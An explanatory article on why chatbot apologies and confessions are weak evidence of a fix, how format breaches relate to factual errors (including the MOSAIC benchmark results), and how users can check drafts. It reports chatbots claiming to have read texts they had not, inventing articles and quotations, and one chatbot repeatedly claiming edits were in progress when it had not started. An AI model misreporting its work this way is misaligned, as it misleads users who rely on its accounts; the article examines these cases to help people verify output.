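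One reader commented that the same thing had happened with a link to a newsletter whose title was a pun. ChatGPT invented one article from the title, apologised and invented another. That reader now pastes in the text. As with the posts about misbehaving agents, we can't tell from these stories how often this happens. GPT-4o is also an old model. Marcus expected reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which could read links to some degree, to do better in this kind of conversation but to make other things up.

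### Why an apology is not evidence of a repair

A model generates an apology the same way it generates the rest of its reply, and it is likely to apologise after a complaint whether or not it can fix the mistake. An apology would be evidence of a fix only if models apologised more often when they had fixed the mistake than when they hadn't. In the exchange about the memory essay, ChatGPT conceded the point after both complaints, but it invented another essay after the first and described the real one after the second.

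ChatGPT wrote that it had assumed the subject from the title, which is probably true. However, the writer had just suggested that explanation, so ChatGPT could have given it simply by agreeing. It then made the same mistake again in the same reply, because the essay still wasn't in its context.

When the user doesn't suggest an explanation, the model may offer one that doesn't fit. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) printed an exchange in which ChatGPT admitted inventing a study about tweets and citations, and apologised. When asked how it had made the mistake, it answered that it had no access to studies newer than its 2021 knowledge cutoff. According to the article, this avoided the question. A gap in the model's knowledge may explain why it couldn't name a real study, but not why it invented one.

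A chatbot's confession can be true, but believing it requires other evidence. In Blackbird Writers' *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?*, a writer named Tim describes a chatbot that was supposedly editing a text for him. Over three days, it kept telling him it needed another hour or two. When he asked whether it was being honest, it admitted it hadn't started, said it wasn't designed for long-term analysis, and expressed regret and shame. He told it to do the edits immediately, and it finished in less than five minutes.

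The model's admission that it hadn't started is believable, because a chat model does nothing between replies unless the product has started a background task. Tim could have known this on the first day without asking. The other explanation is less convincing, since the job took under five minutes once he insisted.

Guinzburg's ChatGPT apparently called itself "careless and dishonest". Marcus argues that this was also just text that suited the context, and that the model couldn't lie in the usual sense because it had no intentions. So a harsh confession doesn't show that the model meant to deceive the user, just as a polite apology doesn't show that it has stopped making things up.

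The user has better evidence that the model has corrected the problem if it produces something it could have written only with access to the essay, such as its last sentence. The user still has to compare that sentence with the original, because ChatGPT also gave Guinzburg invented quotations.

### Whether a disobedient model is also an inaccurate one

After an exchange like this, a user may decide that a model which can't follow instructions can't be trusted with facts either. A reasonable argument for this is that one cause can produce both failures. When a program shortens a long conversation, it may drop the word limit along with the source the model was supposed to use. A weak model may be bad at both counting words and remembering dates. A model with strong habits may write an article of the usual length about the usual subject, whatever the user asked for.

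But either kind of failure can occur without the other. A model can keep an account of the Johnstown flood under 600 words without knowing anything about the flood, and it can give the correct date in an account twice as long as requested. In the reading-list experiment, the models obeyed the journals-only rule more often when they used reasoning, but they also attached more false journal names to real papers.

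In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT's Reliability in Generating Biographical Text Outputs*, Oloyede, Luca and Milke gave ChatGPT detailed information about parliamentary candidates and asked for a neutral report of no more than 250 words. Their long list of rules also set the order of topics, ruled out dates and banned words such as "multifaceted". They submitted the request every hour for a day and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on length, structure, style and use of language.

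None of those 24 replies scored 5 on anything. They averaged 3.1 for length and 2.4 for structure, but the researchers still described the content as generally accurate. When the researchers then sorted the same kinds of rules under clear headings, ChatGPT began to meet the word limit and avoid the banned words, although it still had trouble with structure.

If headings in a prompt can make that much difference, a broken word limit may have more to do with how the user arranged the rules than with the accuracy of the reply. This is only suggestive, because the scores measured compliance with the rules. "Generally accurate" was the researchers' impression, and they reported no count of factual errors.

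One of their rules could even make a biography less accurate. They told ChatGPT to replace "His political interests included" with "His political interests are likely to include". If the supplied information states that a candidate worked on housing policy, following this rule would present a known fact as a guess.

### A benchmark that compares different kinds of compliance

A much larger test measured whether models that meet one requirement also tend to meet others. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) created MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 requests for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos about eight products and services. Each request included a short product description and one to 20 requirements from a pool of 21.

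Programs checked requirements such as short paragraphs, lists marked with dashes and answers in JSON, a format for structured data. GPT-4o-mini graded requirements that called for judgement, such as tone and clarity, from 0 to 10. The researchers tested seven models in November 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

Two of the requirements sound like tests of truth. "Report correct features" requires accurate product names, features and figures, and the models met it in 93 to almost 100 percent of their responses. "Substantiate every claim" requires a reason or evidence in the text for every significant claim, and the models met it in 78 to 93 percent.

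Purpura and colleagues measured how closely the scores for different requirements were related, using the correlation coefficient r. It is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. For these two requirements, r was between 0.21 and 0.44 in five of the seven models. The results list only correlations stronger than 0.2, and the other two models don't appear for this pair.

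These correlations are modest. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other, here between 4 and 20 percent. Purpura and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign that asking a model for correct facts also encourages it to give supporting evidence.

But neither score measures how well a model recalls facts about the world. To score correct features, GPT-4o-mini compared the text with the product description that the model had received. A savings account, for example, counts as having a 4.5 percent yield and no monthly fee because the description lists them. The score shows how well a model repeats facts it was given, which is much easier than recalling what happened in Johnstown.

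To assess whether claims were substantiated, the judge looked for support in the text but didn't check whether that support was true. The instruction includes an example sentence in which something is faster "because it uses a next-generation processor". The smartphone description covers the display, cameras and battery but doesn't mention a processor. A review that borrowed the example would have supported its claim with an invented fact.

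The grading was also lenient, because a score of 5 counted as a pass even though the judge's scale described it as neutral. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's verdicts agreed with those of two human experts at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94.

Some of the correlations may come from the judge. For Gemini's responses, the grades for correct features and positive language had a correlation of 0.67, although cheerful wording can't make a product description more accurate. Every Gemini response passed the positive language requirement, so this correlation must come from finer differences between the judge's grades. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded both requirements and may have given well-written texts higher grades for both.

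Comparing correct features with the requirements that a program checked is a more useful way to decide whether disobedience predicts errors. In six of the seven models, no correlation was stronger than 0.2. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, which had correlations of about 0.22 for two requirements, varying sentence length and ending with a special marker.

DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the instruction to put the text into dashed lists only 7 percent of the time, but its product features were correct 97.5 percent of the time. A user who threw away every draft without the right lists would have lost nearly all of them, including many accurate ones.

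Some disobedience comes from instructions that conflict. When given a target for easy reading and a list of required keywords, most of the models tended to meet one at the expense of the other. Phrases such as "FDIC insured" make a text harder to read by the formula that Purpura and colleagues used, so a model may miss the reading target because it used the keywords.

### What a broken format rule tells the user

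A broken format rule can be evidence of a factual error even when the two are only weakly correlated. Suppose a user collects 1,000 factual drafts, and 20 percent contain a serious error. Suppose also that a format breach, such as twice the requested length, appears in 30 percent of the drafts with an error and 15 percent of the rest.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
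| Format breach | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| No format breach | 140 | 680 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 drafts that break an instruction, 60 (33 percent) contain a serious error, compared with 20 percent of all drafts. Of the 820 that follow the instructions, 140 (17 percent) contain one. A broken instruction therefore gives the user a little more reason to worry about a draft, but there is hardly any more reason to trust a draft that follows them all.

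Rejecting every draft with a breach would remove 60 bad drafts and 120 good ones, and the remaining drafts would still contain 70 percent of the serious errors. The correlation between breaches and errors in this example is about 0.16, which is too low to appear in MOSAIC's published lists, so the benchmark can't rule out a connection of this size.

The kind of instruction also matters. If the user tells the model to use only an attached article and the draft includes a witness who doesn't appear in it, that breach is much closer to a factual error than an extra paragraph is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and such breaches appear in 60 percent of those drafts and 5 percent of the rest. Then 160 drafts would have a breach, and 120 of them, or 75 percent, would contain a serious error.

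Looking up the facts can be far more informative. Suppose 20 percent of drafts contain a serious error, and a user's search for every named person and source flags 80 percent of those drafts and 5 percent of the others. A flagged draft would then have an 80 percent chance of containing a serious error, and an unflagged draft would have a 5 percent chance. The false alarms might come from real people who left few records.

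### Checks for someone using a model to draft

The simplest precaution is to give the model the text itself. The model may not be able to read a linked page, and both the newsletter writer and the commenter got invented articles when they supplied links. Pasting in the essay immediately produced a recognisable summary. For the Johnstown account, the user could paste in a reliable history of the flood and ask for a 600-word version, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training.

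Before relying on the result, the user should check that the text arrived by asking for its first and last sentences and comparing them with the source. The user can also ask a question that the title can't answer. For example, nobody could tell from "Overdrawn At The Memory Bank" that the essay discusses an AI tool called Base44. Asking "Did you read it?" isn't enough, because ChatGPT claimed to have read the memory essay when it evidently hadn't.

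The newsletter writer also asked for an analysis without saying what ChatGPT should do if the link failed. A better request would be "Use only the text below. If it doesn't contain the answer, write 'not found'." Earlier experiments with citations suggest that models cite less when they are allowed to be uncertain, though they may also leave out things that are true. Nobody in these exchanges tried such a request with a link. A user could test one by asking a question whose answer they know is missing from the text.

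If the model has invented something, another complaint may only produce another apology. The user can instead find out what the model lacked and supply it. Tim could have asked for the first edited page as soon as his chatbot promised to finish later. When ChatGPT described an essay about a film, the writer could have pasted in the real essay before getting the summary about a dead brother.

Names, quotations and references need checking outside the conversation. Bauder (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the content distributor King Features had fired a writer who used AI to produce a story recommending summer books, some of which didn't exist. Searching a library catalogue for each title would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of AI.

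The user has to check a quotation by finding the words in the original source, since the person quoted may be real but have said something else on the same subject.

Checking a few details at random is often not enough. Suppose two of the 20 names, dates and quotations in a Johnstown draft are invented. A user who checks five at random has about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one invention, and a user who checks ten has about a 76 percent chance. If time is short, it makes sense to start with the details that would do the most damage if wrong, such as an accusation or a quotation from a named person. Finding one invention is a good reason to check the rest.
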